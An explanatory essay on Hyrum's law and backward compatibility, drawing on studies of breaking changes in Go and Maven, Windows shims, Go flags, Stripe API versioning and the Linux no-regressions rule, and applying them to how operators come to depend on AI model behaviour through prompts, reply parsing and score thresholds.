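# Hyrum's law and backward compatibility as constraints on fixing AI behavior

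## What Hyrum's law says, and how often software changes break users

Hyrum's law is a software engineers' rule of thumb that once a system has enough users, somebody will rely on each thing it observably does, including things its makers never promised and would rather remove. In ordinary software, this means that fixing a flaw in one program can stop another from working. Companies that sell access to AI models now face the same problem. They sometimes change a model after release to remove a habit they regard as a mistake, such as flattering people or refusing harmless requests, but businesses and individuals may already have arranged their work around that habit.

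The company that trains a model and serves it is the provider. An operator is a business or developer that builds a product on the provider's model: a booking assistant for a clinic, say, or a tool that sorts customers' emails. A user is the person who talks to the model, directly or through an operator's product. Any operator or user whose work or habits rely on a given behavior is a dependant of that behavior. A correction is a deliberate change to a deployed model meant to remove a behavior its maker judges wrong. (The maker may of course judge badly.)

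An interface is the part of a system that outsiders touch, such as a car's steering wheel and pedals. The engine and wheels are the implementation, the way the system does its work. Much software takes the form of libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other programs, called clients, use. A library's application programming interface, or API, lists what a client may call, what it must supply and what kind of result it gets back. The promise, or contract, is whatever the documentation commits the maker to. Observable behavior is everything a client can notice, promised or not. Suppose a function promises to return a shop's customers and happens to return them in alphabetical order. A program that prints an alphabetical list without sorting it works until the maker speeds up the function and the order changes. Although the maker kept every promise, this is a breaking change,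 because something built on the system no longer works as before.

The interface to an AI model is simple, since an operator's program just sends and receives text. The provider documents the format of requests, the length limits and the price, and may describe in general terms how the model should behave. It makes no commitment about most of what people notice, such as how long the model's answers run, whether it opens with a compliment, which medical questions it declines, and which mistakes it makes so regularly that an operator has written code to undo them. Hyrum's law concerns these behaviors, and it isn't limited to software libraries. Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, points out that backward compatibility (keeping a new version working for people who used the old one) is a concern in all kinds of systems, including some that are not software, and that users can force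 a maker to maintain compatibility it never wanted.

### The law and its stronger form

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, spent five years improving the company's core C++ libraries and then worked on tools for large-scale code changes. Through this work, he found that even the simplest change to a library could cause failures in some distant system. "With a sufficient number of users of an API," he wrote, "it does not matter what you promise in the contract ..." His fellow engineer Titus Winters named this observation Hyrum's law and popularized it.

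Different users rely on different things, usually without noticing, and everything they in fact rely on makes up the implicit interface, as opposed to the documented one. Wright's stronger claim is that as users multiply, the implicit interface grows until it matches the implementation exactly, and the maker can no longer change any part freely. In his example, a maker promises nothing about how fast a function runs, but users get used to its speed and consider a slower version broken. Makers in this position sometimes keep a known flaw because users' programs need it, which engineers call bug-for-bug compatibility. Microsoft, for example, has used small pieces of intermediary code called shims to give old Windows programs the old behavior.

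Taken literally, "all observable behaviors" is an overstatement, because some behaviors are of no use to anyone. Wright himself presents the complete merging of interface and implementation as the logical extreme of the idea. It is more useful to ask how fast a real system approaches that extreme.

### Why the number of users matters

Some arithmetic shows why a quirk that is safe to remove from a small system becomes unsafe to remove from a large one. Let p be the chance that any one user relies on the quirk. The chance that this user does not is 1 − p. If n users make their choices independently of one another, the chance that none of them relies on it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance that at least one does is therefore

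1 − (1 − p)^n

If one user in 100,000 relies on a quirk, the chance that at least one of 1,000 users does is about 1%. With 100,000 users it is 63%, and with a million it is 99.995%. In general, if each of n users has probability p of relying on a quirk, the maker can almost always remove it without anybody noticing when n is well below 1/p, and almost never when n is well above it.

The formula gives the chance that a quirk has at least one dependant. The average number of dependants is n times p, or ten among a million users. A change can therefore be nearly certain to break something for somebody and still leave about 999,990 of those users unaffected. Systems also have many quirks. If a system has 500, each with the same p, a maker with only 1,000 users should expect about five quirks to have a dependant.

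The weak point is the assumption that users choose independently, because they copy from each other. They follow the same tutorial, start from the same template, or build on one popular product that has the quirk. Suppose the 100,000 users in the example came in groups of 100, with each group copying a single template. They would make only 1,000 independent choices, and the chance that anybody relies on the quirk would fall from 63% to 1%. But if somebody did, 100 users would break together. The average number of users relying on the quirk is one in both cases, but copying replaces frequent small breakages with rare large ones. A maker who has seen many harmless changes may therefore be too confident that the next one will be harmless.

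### Do people really use everything?

The value of p has to be measured. The most direct test of the law is in *API Beauty is in the eye of the Clients*, by Harrand, Benelallam and colleagues (2019). They noticed that the law seemed to contradict earlier research, which had found that clients use only a small part of most APIs. To see which was right, they took the 94 most popular libraries in Maven Central, the main public repository of code for Java and related languages, as of September 2018. They searched the compiled code of more than 800,000 client programs for references to each public type, meaning each class, interface or annotation that a library exposes.

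Both observations held. With enough clients, most types had at least one user, and every public element in a library's most used version very likely did too. Yet every library also had a small core that was enough for the great majority of clients. For example, version 2.3.1 of the gson library had 6,317 clients. Moving all of them to a rival library would require conversion rules for 162 types, but rules for 20 types would be enough for 5,669 clients (90%), and the other 142 would be needed only for the remaining 648.

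Studies that count far fewer clients per library find that much less of each library is used, as the formula would predict. Keshani, Vos and Proksch (2023), in *On the relation of method popularity to breaking changes*, sampled 384 Maven libraries with 7,190 dependent packages between them, or about 19 per library. The least popular library in Harrand's set had 7,007 clients. In Keshani's sample, 87% of the public methods (single callable functions, a finer unit than types) were never called by another library. *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (2025) looked at 50 dependent projects per library and found that they used 16% of the available methods on average. Of the 1,308 methods they used in one library, Apache HttpComponents Client, 1,085 were used by only one project. Because so many methods had only one user among the 50 projects, a larger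 sample would very likely have found users for more of the unused methods.

*Lightweight Syntactic API Usage Analysis with UCov* (2024) treats the law's prediction as empirically verified for Maven Central. This slightly overstates the evidence, because Harrand and colleagues counted the use of public types, which libraries openly offer, and the law matters most for behaviors that libraries never offered. Some evidence on these comes from parts of libraries that their makers marked "internal" to discourage outside use. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, a review of 97 studies by Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), cites a count in which about 4.8% of Maven clients used such parts anyway. When those clients updated, 20.6% of the updates broke something, compared with 11.58% of updates in general.

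### Counting the breakages

Many incompatible changes to a popular library do no damage, even though somebody uses nearly everything in it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of the Go programming language, shows how both can be true. The researchers collected Go projects with more than five stars (users' bookmarks) from GitHub, the code-hosting site. After cleaning, the set held 5,604 libraries in some 124,000 versions and 23,929 client projects in some 533,000 versions. Their tool compared successive versions of each library to find 39 kinds of incompatible change, such as removing a function or altering what it accepts. It then resolved every name in the clients' code to check whether they used what had changed.

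The study measured harm by looking at upgrades that should have been safe. Under semantic versioning, the usual convention for numbering releases, the first number goes up when a release may break clients, and a change to only the second or third number means it should not. Of these upgrades, 28.6% contained a breaking change. Clients used only 3.1% of the breaking changes in the study (11,304 of 363,428), but those changes reached 33.3% of downstream client programs (50,485 of 151,589).

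The kinds of change differed enormously in how much harm they did.

| Kind of change in the Go study | Number found | Used by clients | Client programs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 131,565 | 829 (0.6%) | 2,329 |
| Value of a constant changed | 26,955 | 594 (2.2%) | 18,788 |
| Method added to an interface type | 30,563 | 2,660 (8.7%) | 22,899 |
| All kinds | 363,428 | 11,304 (3.1%) | 50,485 |

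Removing a function was the most common change, but it affected hardly anyone, presumably because makers mostly remove functions that nobody calls. Changing a fixed value, such as a default setting, looks less drastic, but the 594 changed values that clients used affected about 32 client programs each, compared with about three for each removed function in use.

The 33.3% describes what would happen if clients upgraded, since the authors analyzed code and did not observe failures. It covers only clients of libraries whose next release contained a breaking change, so it measures the risk for clients facing such an upgrade. The 151,589 programs must be versions of programs, because the study has only 23,929 client projects. A project with many releases therefore counts many times. The detection tool was right in 91 of 100 cases the authors checked by hand.

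*Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) found that 7.9% of a random sample of clients on Maven Central, 1,237 of 15,701, would have broken on moving to the next release of a library they used. The share was 5.0% for the smallest kind of release and 11.7% for major releases, whose version numbers signal that changes may break clients. The study replicated earlier work that had concluded that breaking changes do significant damage to clients. The earlier team had injected changes into old versions of a library one at a time and counted the compilation errors in client programs, a method Ochoa and colleagues suspected of exaggerating the damage. They instead compared library versions over 119,879 upgrades and traced whether each sampled client's code used anything that had changed. On a benchmark of 345 test cases, the tool they used to detect broken code was correct in 96.3%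 of its reports and caught 98.5% of the real errors.

A third and a thirteenth look like a flat contradiction, but much of the gap comes from the denominators. Only 22.0% of the Maven upgrades contained a breaking change at all. If clients were spread evenly over upgrades, 7.9% of all clients would be about 36% of the clients facing a breaking one, close to the Go figure. They surely are not spread evenly, so the agreement may owe something to luck. Both percentages are in any case shares of clients. (The Go paper's introduction cites the Maven 7.9% as a share of changes, which it is not.)

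A finding by Ochoa and colleagues makes these numbers less reassuring. Most clients avoided breaking because they did not use the part that changed, and those that did use it usually broke.

### Changes that leave the signature alone

The Go and Maven counts compare signatures, the formal descriptions of what functions accept and return. They therefore mostly miss behavioral breaking changes, in which a function's behavior changes but its signature stays the same. For AI models, these are the only breaking changes that matter much, since a corrected model still takes in text and returns text.

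*Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small breaking change. A chat program that runs polls about where to go for coffee used a function from lodash, a popular JavaScript library, to pick three venues at random. Given the number three, the old version of the function returned a list of three venues, but the new version ignored the number and returned a single venue. The call did not crash, because JavaScript does not check how many arguments a program passes to a function. The program stored an empty list of venues and six of its tests failed, with error messages that named the test file but not lodash.

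That program had tests that failed, but *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) describes a change that a sensible client test would miss. A function in a Java text library split a string into words and returned them as a list. A maintainer tidying the code replaced its body with a standard one-line shortcut. The new function returned the same words in the same order, but the list now had a fixed length, so any client that tried to add a word would get an error. The list also shared its storage with the library's own copy, so rearranging one rearranged the other. A test that checks that "apple,banana" yields two items, apple and banana, passes before and after the change. The maintainers later repaired the function.

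Monce and colleagues give two reasons why users' own tests miss such changes. Either the tests never run the affected part of the library, or they check too little of the result to detect the change. People write tests to check their own logic, and according to *BreakGuard* (2026), tests aimed specifically at a library's behavior are rare. Monce and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hejderup and Gousios planted artificial faults in the libraries of 262 Java projects. The tests caught 47% of the faults in libraries the projects used directly and 35% of those in libraries they used indirectly, through other libraries.

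A client's tests can miss even crude faults in a library. Monce and colleagues took two Java libraries and 27 of their clients, and changed library methods that the clients' tests reached, one at a time, so that each returned nothing or zero. The tests detected 89% of 158 such changes. Their tool, which records everything that passes between client and library and compares the recordings before and after a change, detected 96%. The study is preliminary and its faults were far cruder than real ones. Ordinary tests would probably do worse on subtler changes.

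Jayasuriya and colleagues, also cited by Monce's team, upgraded the libraries of 8,086 Maven packages and saw test failures in only 2.3% of cases. This frequently cited figure could mean that behavior rarely changes in ways that matter, or that tests usually miss the changes that do. The planted-fault results suggest that missed changes are at least part of the explanation. Users can't rely on release notes either. *Who Broke Me?* cites an earlier study by Mostafa and colleagues in which library developers had documented only 27.7% of the behavioral incompatibilities found. In the same study, 18% of the resulting client bugs were still unfixed, although most developers had tried to fix them.

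### What the maker can know beforehand

From the maker's side, most changes break nobody and a few break a great many users. A policy of never changing anything would therefore be far too cautious, because it would protect thousands of functions that no one calls for the sake of a few dozen that matter. *BreakBot* (2021) similarly argues that a breaking change to a library damages stability only if it breaks clients, and that most do not, though maintainers tend to assume that all of them do harm. It would be more sensible to find the few dangerous changes and handle them carefully.

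Keshani and colleagues checked whether maintainers avoid breaking the methods that many clients use, and found no evidence that they do. Popular methods broke about as often as obscure ones, and one explanation they offer is that maintainers do not know which of their methods are popular. Ochoa and colleagues had guessed that developers mainly break the parts few people use, to explain the low rate of breakage they found, 7.9%. Keshani's team measured the popularity of each method, so their evidence is better on this point. But if most of an API has no users, the rate of breakage can be low even when maintainers make no effort to spare popular methods.

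The maker could instead build every known client against the new version and run each client's tests before releasing it. *BreakBot* describes this technique and notes that it takes considerable time and computing. It can also miss problems. If clients' tests catch fewer than half of the faults planted in libraries they use directly, a change could pass all of the tests and still break some clients.

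The maker of a library can check how clients use it, since much client code is public, and both the Go and the Maven studies depended on that. An AI provider is in a worse position because, although it handles the requests and replies, operators' software processes the replies on their own machines, and users' expectations of the model aren't written down. The provider's own list of changes may also be incomplete, because correcting one behavior can produce negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A library's maker can search clients' code for a function's name and safely delete the function if it is unused, but a provider can't do the same for a habit of tone or a pattern of refusal, because these have no name to search for.

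## How software makers fix a flaw while keeping old programs working

A software maker who learns that users' programs depend on a flaw can keep the flaw, or remove it and let those programs fail. Over several decades, software companies have developed ways to avoid or soften that choice. The methods differ mainly in who does the extra work. Microsoft has long used such methods because people expect each new version of Windows to run programs that other companies wrote for earlier versions.

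### How a Windows shim works

When a Windows program opens a window, saves a file or reserves memory, it calls a Windows function. The program's author can't know where in memory that function will be on a customer's computer. The program file therefore contains an import address table, which has a slot for each outside function the program uses. Windows writes the addresses into the slots when the program starts, and each later call goes to the address in its slot.

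To apply a shim, Windows puts a different address in the slot. According to Microsoft's *Understanding Shims*, the program then makes the same call, but the call goes to the shim's code. The shim can change the request before passing it to Windows, or return its own answer. A shim can also intercept GetProcAddress, the Windows function some programs use to look up other functions while running. Suppose an old program refuses to start unless the user has administrator rights, although it never uses them. A shim can report to the program that the user has these rights, so the program starts without gaining any more power over the computer.

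Windows also keeps a list of the programs to treat this way. Raymond Chen, a developer on the Windows team, explained in Microsoft's *Why not just block the apps that rely on undocumented behavior?* that Windows XP stores the list in a folder named AppPatch, in a format it can scan quickly. Microsoft's *Understanding and Using Compatibility Fixes* tells administrators that they can apply a fix to one version of a program, or to all versions up to and including a given one. Customers can keep using the copy they own, but the program's next release doesn't get the fix automatically, so the vendor still has a reason to repair the program.

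Microsoft had two alternatives to a shim, and both looked worse. Its engineers could change the Windows function back, but they would lose the improvement and might break other programs. They could also write exceptions for particular programs into the function, but Microsoft expected this to make Windows harder to maintain and less reliable in the long run. A shim sits outside the core system and affects only the program that needs it. Chen welcomed moving fixes out of the core for that reason, though he acknowledged that some had to stay there.

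### SimCity and the Windows 95 heap

Programs request blocks of memory from the operating system and return them, which is called freeing them, when finished. Reading a block after freeing it is a bug, but the program may still work correctly if nothing has overwritten the block.

Jon Ross, who wrote the original SimCity for Windows 3.x, mistakenly had the game use memory after freeing it. The software developer Joel Spolsky retold Ross's story in *Strategy Letter II* on Joel on Software. The game ran well on Windows 3.x, which left the freed memory as it was, but failed when Microsoft tested it on early versions of Windows 95. Microsoft's engineers traced the failure to the game, then added code to Windows that checked for SimCity and, if it was running, made the memory allocator (the part of the system that hands out memory) wait before releasing freed blocks.

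Spolsky told the story again in *How Microsoft Lost the API War*, on Joel on Software. In this version the game had worked on DOS, Microsoft's older operating system, and the engineers had to take its compiled code apart to find the error. Both accounts are secondhand and they differ on the older system, but they describe the same fix.

The SimCity code was part of Windows 95 itself. A later shim, EmulateHeap, could do the same job for any program. Chen wrote in Microsoft's *Windows Confidential* that the engineers recompiled the source code of the Windows 95 heap, the pool of memory that programs draw from, and shipped it inside later versions of Windows. A program under this shim gets the old heap, including its accidental behavior. One kind of program requests two blocks, frees both, requests a third and relies on the third having the same address as the first, because on Windows 95 it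 did. Reproducing such accidents is called bug-for-bug compatibility. The drawback is that the program misses later improvements, such as a heap that leaves fewer unusable gaps in memory.

Chen also explained why old programs contain so many of these mistakes. A programmer in 1995 would have noticed and fixed a mistake that crashed Windows 95. If Windows 95 tolerated the mistake, the programmer did not notice it and shipped the program. Old programs are therefore full of errors that their original system tolerated, even if that system tolerated no more errors overall than its successors.

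### Why Microsoft paid for other companies' mistakes

Chen explained that Microsoft spends its engineers' time on errors in someone else's game because customers refuse to upgrade if a program they need will stop working: "It takes only one incompatible program to sour an upgrade." In his example, a company uses a word processor that doesn't run on Windows XP. The vendor might sell the company a newer version for $150 a copy, which triples the cost of upgrading, or might have gone out of business. Chen recalled a survey in which nearly every corporation had at least one program that it would not upgrade without. Often the company's own staff had written the program and its author had left, and in some cases nobody had the source code.

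The companies that had made the mistakes had little reason to fix them. While preparing Windows 95, Chen called one game company after another to offer help, and none of them cared. A game sold for a few months, so its maker had already earned its money by the time a new Windows came out. Customers couldn't fix the games themselves, and Microsoft stood to lose sales if the games stayed broken.

Chen relied on a survey he recalled from memory and on his own phone calls, and he was defending his own work. But his point about incentives doesn't depend much on the survey, since a company that earns nothing from a repair will seldom make one. Spolsky went further and argued that Microsoft's obsession with compatibility was why people were willing to move to Windows 95. He may be right, but Microsoft never sold a version of Windows 95 without the fixes for older programs such as SimCity, so there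 is nothing to compare it with.

Many engineers thought that a program that breaks the rules should fail. Spolsky counted Apple's Macintosh developers among them. Some programmers writing for the Macintosh had made their software faster by copying addresses out of a system table and calling them directly, against the instructions in Apple's manual. Their programs stopped working with the next version of the system. If a vendor had closed by then, its customers lost the program.

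A more serious objection to shims is that they remove the pressure on vendors to repair anything. Microsoft's rule about versions partly answers this objection, but it works only if the program will have a next version. Microsoft recommends shims in three situations, including when a company wrote the program for itself and when the vendor has ended support. If the vendor has ended support, a temporary shim can easily become permanent.

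### What a shim can't do

Shim code runs inside the program it helps, and Windows gives it the same permissions as the program, so it can't bypass a security mechanism. Microsoft's example is User Account Control, the Windows 7 prompt that asks people to approve a program's use of administrator rights. A shim can make a program request those rights or stop requesting them, but it can't approve the request. It also can't repair code in the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, which includes device drivers and parts of some antivirus products. The program's author could make any of a shim's repairs by changing the program itself.

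A shim also has to intercept the call it is meant to redirect. In Microsoft's *Brain Dump*, an Internet Explorer developer described an old toolbar whose dialog boxes stopped appearing in version 10. The browser used shims to adjust the calls that toolbars made to open windows. This toolbar was built with an old library for Windows 95 and 98, and its calls went to that library instead of directly to Windows, so the shims did not catch them. The library also contained its own copy of GetProcAddress, the Windows function that looks up other functions, so the shims missed the later lookup too. Microsoft could have written another shim, but because the toolbar was obscure, the team asked the vendor to change it instead.

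Even Microsoft limited its help. This method takes more work with each case that engineers must investigate by hand, and users of obscure programs are the most likely to go without help.

### Flags and deadlines

A flag is a setting that switches a particular behavior on or off. It moves some of the work from the maker to the users, who must choose which behavior they want. The maintainers of Go use flags, called GODEBUG settings, for changes that their compatibility rules allow but that may still break programs. Go 1.21, for example, made it an error for a program to trigger an emergency stop, which Go calls a panic, without giving a reason. Programmers who need the old behavior can write "panicnil=1" in their project.

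Most of them don't have to write even that. Each project has a file that records the version of Go it was written for, and newer tools set their defaults to match, so a project marked 1.20 keeps the 1.20 behavior when its owner installs Go 1.21. The owner gets the new behavior by changing the recorded version, presumably when someone is ready to test the result. Where possible, the maintainers also attach a counter to each flag that records how often the old setting made a difference while a program ran. A team can use the counter to find out whether it depends on the old behavior or just never turned it off.

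The maintainers must keep two versions of the code working for at least two years, or four releases. Programmers can set each flag separately, so ten on-off flags allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody is likely to test them all.

A deadline ends this burden. The maker changes the default, keeps an option that restores the old behavior, announces the earliest date for removing that option, and then removes it. In Go 1.18, the maintainers stopped accepting most security certificates that relied on SHA-1, an aging method of producing a digital fingerprint, but they left a flag for people who still needed them. An earlier version of Go's documentation gave 1.22 as the earliest release that might drop the flag. The maintainers removed it in 1.24, about a year after 1.22. They also moved the earliest removal of another flag, which concerned tools that analyze Go code, from 1.24 to 1.27. Neither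 delay broke a commitment, because the maintainers had given only the earliest possible release for each removal. But a maker who extends deadlines may teach users to wait for an extension instead of updating their programs.

According to the draft notes for version 1.27, Go's maintainers removed the tools flag and another that controlled timers after their deadlines passed. The timer flag had lasted exactly the minimum four releases. A project still set to use the old behavior will fail to build. That is inconvenient, but the owner finds out at once. If the project built normally instead, the program would behave differently in a way its tests might not catch.

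### Versioned interfaces

The payments company Stripe lets each customer stay on an old version of its interface. When it makes a breaking change, it publishes a new version named by date, such as 2017-02-14. A Stripe engineer explained in *Why Doesn't Stripe Automatically Upgrade API Versions?* that the company locks each account to the version current at the account's first request, and that it was then publishing tens of new versions a year. Stripe promises in *API upgrades* not to change a customer's version until the customer is ready. According to Stripe, customers can also name a different version in a single request, so they can try the new behavior before they switch.

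Keeping old versions working is very comfortable for customers at first, but a business that has stayed on one version for six years must deal with six years of changes when it wants a new feature. Stripe, meanwhile, has to keep producing every old form of response, and even ten new versions a year would leave a hundred to support after a decade. According to *How should Stripe deprecate APIs?*, an account of the company's policy in about 2016, Stripe tried to limit the problem by designing interfaces to last. Its engineers were to build a test application without the new interface, then convert the application to use it, so that they would discover where the conversion was awkward.

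Versioning works well for cosmetic flaws, such as an awkwardly named field in a response. It works badly for dangerous ones, because every customer on an old version remains exposed until they choose to upgrade.

### The Linux rule

Linux kernel developers generally keep one set of behavior for all users. Their rule, set out in the kernel documentation's *Handling regressions*, is that updating the kernel must not break anything people use. If an update does break something, the developers must fix or withdraw the change, and they may not tell users to update their other programs instead.

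Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has applied the rule regardless of who was at fault, even when programs relied on undocumented behavior or a bug. In his words, "once user space depends on kernel bugs, they become features pretty much by definition", where user space means all the programs that run outside the kernel. In 2019, just before a release, he withdrew a change that contained no error and had improved how the kernel read and wrote data. He did so because the change had exposed an old bug in an unrelated part of the kernel, and a user's upgrade had failed.

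The rule is less restrictive than it sounds because it protects users, so developers may change anything if nobody notices. They treat a complaint from someone whose work has stopped as decisive, and a failing test only as a warning. When Torvalds thinks a fix might break someone's system, he sometimes advises developers to make it cleanly, release it and be ready to revert it. This takes little effort and reveals dependence that no one could find in advance, but it leaves the first people affected with a broken system.

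Torvalds introduced the rule because developers working on how computers go to sleep and wake up kept breaking one machine while repairing another, and couldn't tell whether the system as a whole was improving. Repairs now accumulate because each one has to leave existing users unharmed.

Most of the burden falls on the developers, who aim to repair a severe breakage within two or three days of finding its cause and give such work priority over nearly everything else. Thorsten Leemhuis tracks reports of breakages as a volunteer, with occasional help. Earlier attempts to track them by hand were so exhausting that people gave up.

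Torvalds also makes an exception when nobody reports a breakage for years. By then most people may rely on the new behavior, and restoring the old one would break their programs. Users who report a breakage early therefore have a much stronger claim to a fix.

### Preventing dependence by varying the behavior

All of these methods deal with dependence after it has formed, but designers can sometimes prevent it. In Go, a map is a table that pairs one thing with another, such as days of the week with numbers. The language never specified the order in which a program visits the entries, but programmers would have been tempted to rely on any fixed order, so the designers made it vary. In the notes for version 1, the maintainers of Go warned that this change might break some programs and that no tool could find them, so programmers would have to check their code by hand. Go's own standard code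 contained a few cases, written by people who presumably knew the rule.

The variation doesn't need to be thorough. In a discussion of a slowdown, a Go maintainer explained that the team wanted only enough randomness to keep people from depending on the order of a map's entries, so that it could keep changing how maps work. Other contributors found that a map with nine entries came out in only two different orders. The maintainer replied that even after the planned fix there would be at most eight, and that anyone who wanted real randomness should produce it themselves. The warning was sensible, because programs can come to depend on the variation too. With those two orders, a program that used the map's first entry as its random choice would only ever have chosen two of the nine.

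Deliberately randomizing a program's behavior makes it slightly slower and forces early users to correct their code while there are still few of them. It works only where every variant is equally acceptable. A maker can randomize the order of a list when the order means nothing, but not the prices in it. Language models already vary somewhat because they usually pick their words partly at random, so operators soon learn not to expect the same sentence twice. The length and tone of the models' answers and their pattern of refusals vary much less, so the randomness does little to stop operators from depending on those.

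### When security comes first

When Microsoft was preparing Windows 2000, it loosened the memory allocator so that certain faulty programs wouldn't crash. One program, for example, asked for a larger block of memory and then kept using the old address without checking whether the block had moved. Customers saw only that the program had worked on Windows 95, and they blamed Microsoft. In 2004 and 2005, Microsoft tightened the allocator. A Windows developer described both periods in Microsoft's *The fun days of app-compat testing*.

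Windows XP Service Pack 2 reversed this policy for buffer overruns, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory and corrupts adjacent data. Attackers can use these errors to take over a program. The new memory allocator surrounded each block with guard buffers, small areas that the program should never touch. When the program freed the block, Windows checked the guard buffers and shut the program down if they had been overwritten. Programs that depended on the old allocator could still run in a compatibility mode. Microsoft thus made the safe behavior the default and left the risk with people who knowingly kept a faulty program.

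A compatibility fix can sometimes protect security. If an old program needs to write to a protected folder, an administrator might loosen the folder's permissions, which makes the whole computer less secure. Microsoft points out that a shim can instead redirect that program's files to a private folder.

Some security changes can't wait for users to upgrade. Go's maintainers found that attackers could overload a program by sending it very large encryption keys, so in version 1.22 they limited keys to 8,192 bits. They also added the limit to three older series of Go, even though users of those series had not asked for new behavior, and provided a flag to change the limit.

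Torvalds has been harder to persuade. In 2017 he told the developers of AppArmor, a security component that restricts what programs may do, that he would withdraw their change and accept no more of their work for the time being, because they had spent three weeks denying that it broke anything. His exception for security, as he restated it in January 2026, requires that the flaw be a fundamental and very serious hole and that the developers have been unable to find any way to keep the affected use working. The Linux kernel documentation describes a case where developers did find a way. The kernel had been publishing details about running programs that should have been private. Its developers replaced the values with zeros but kept the fields, so that programs that read them would still work.

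## How businesses come to depend on an AI model's behavior

An operator who builds on an AI model writes instructions in ordinary language and checks whether the results are good enough. The instructions, along with any examples or documents sent with them, are called the prompt. The part sent with every request is called the system prompt. An operator may write "reply with the category only" without knowing that the instruction works because of a tendency that the next version of the model lacks.

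An operator can come to depend on a model's behavior through the prompts it writes, the code that processes the replies, the numbers it uses to sort them, and any extra training it gives the model.

### Prompts tuned by trial and error

Nobody can reliably predict which wording will work best, so operators write a prompt, test it on examples and revise it repeatedly. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested five versions of a prompt on two small open models, with 30 cases for each type of task. Stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction in both models. On a task that required cited answers from supplied documents, adding some general-purpose rules reduced one model's successes from 26 of 30 to 9. The test was small, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance.

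A prompt that survives this process suits the model the operator tested it on but may not suit the next one. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) wrote four prompts that ask a model to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and ran them on five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. One prompt explained in detail what counts as toxic, and another gave a short instruction and two labeled examples. On 1,000 comments from a general website, the detailed prompt was the most accurate with each of the first four models. With text-davinci-003 it scored 93.8%, just ahead of the prompt with examples at 93.3%. OpenAI then scheduled that model for retirement, and with its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the detailed prompt scored 73.3% and the one with examples 82.0%. An operator who had chosen the detailed prompt for its accuracy would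 have ended up with the less accurate of the two.

These accuracy figures mostly measure false alarms, because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that labeled everything non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, better than any of the models. Ma and colleagues report a similar pattern on F1, a score that gives no credit for correctly passing harmless comments. They also tested 174 GitHub discussions. Across both sets, 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and model update lost accuracy.

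Some operators would have experienced such a change without doing anything, because gpt-3.5-turbo was an alias that OpenAI moved from a March 2023 snapshot to a June one. On the general comments, the move lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt and raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% with the prompt that included examples. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, a developer named Misra, who had built data interfaces on GPT, said that developers come to rely on how a model behaves, and it then changes without their knowledge.

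### Code that reads the reply

In many products, software acts on the model's reply without a person seeing it first. The software has to find the part it needs, a step programmers call parsing, and it usually expects that part in a fixed form.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each version 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming, asked for only the code, and sent the replies straight to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June. The June version had started putting three backquotes before and after the code, which makes a chat window display it as code, but the judge tried to run them as part of the program. After the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70%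 of the problems and the March version still solved 52%. A product that ran GPT-4's replies directly would have nearly stopped working, even though the model had become better at programming.

In another test, a smaller change did even more damage. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets. The March version complied 99.5% of the time. The June version complied 0.5% of the time, because it capitalized the first letter of the answer inside the brackets. A person would hardly notice, but a program looking for the exact text "[yes]" would have rejected almost every reply.

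An update can also repair a product by accident. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models, included a program that answered questions by searching Wikipedia and required each reply to follow a fixed format. GPT-4's March version could find the right answer but put it in the wrong format, so the toolkit produced an error message instead. The program's answers matched the correct ones 1.2% of the time with the March version and 37.8% with the June version.

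Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was losing its abilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They argued that a model's capabilities come mostly from its long and expensive initial training, which the company doesn't repeat, while its behavior depends heavily on fine-tuning, cheaper further training that companies repeat regularly. A model can therefore keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the paper hadn't checked whether the code was correct once the extra text was removed, and that all 500 numbers in its test of identifying primes were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite."

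The current version of the paper includes the check on stripped code and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, but the March version may have been good only at easy cases. The composite numbers were drawn at random, so many are even or end in five, whereas the critics had used products of two primes and removed any with a small factor.

The change matters to an operator whether or not the model declined, because on either account the same question got a different answer three months later. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later summarized their finding by saying that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. They accepted that this could break products customers were already using, and that a frustrated user would take little comfort from knowing the capability still existed. The developer Simon Willison (2023) also doubted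 the decline, but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months.

### Cut-off values and fine-tuned versions

Operators also base decisions on whether a model's reply passes a numerical threshold. Suppose an insurer asks a model to rate how suspicious each claim looks, from 0 to 100, and sends every claim above 80 to an investigator. It chose 80 because that produced about 50 claims a day, as many as its investigators could handle. A new version might rank the claims in exactly the same order but give less extreme scores, so that only ten a day pass 80. The replies would still parse, and a test of how well the model ranks claims would not detect the change.

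There is less published evidence on this kind of dependence. Ma and colleagues ran each comment through each of five models 20 times and measured how much the answers agreed. The March 2023 snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo appeared the most consistent, and the June snapshot was much less consistent, although the two were about equally accurate. An operator who sent comments to a human moderator whenever the answers disagreed would presumably have needed more moderators after the June update.

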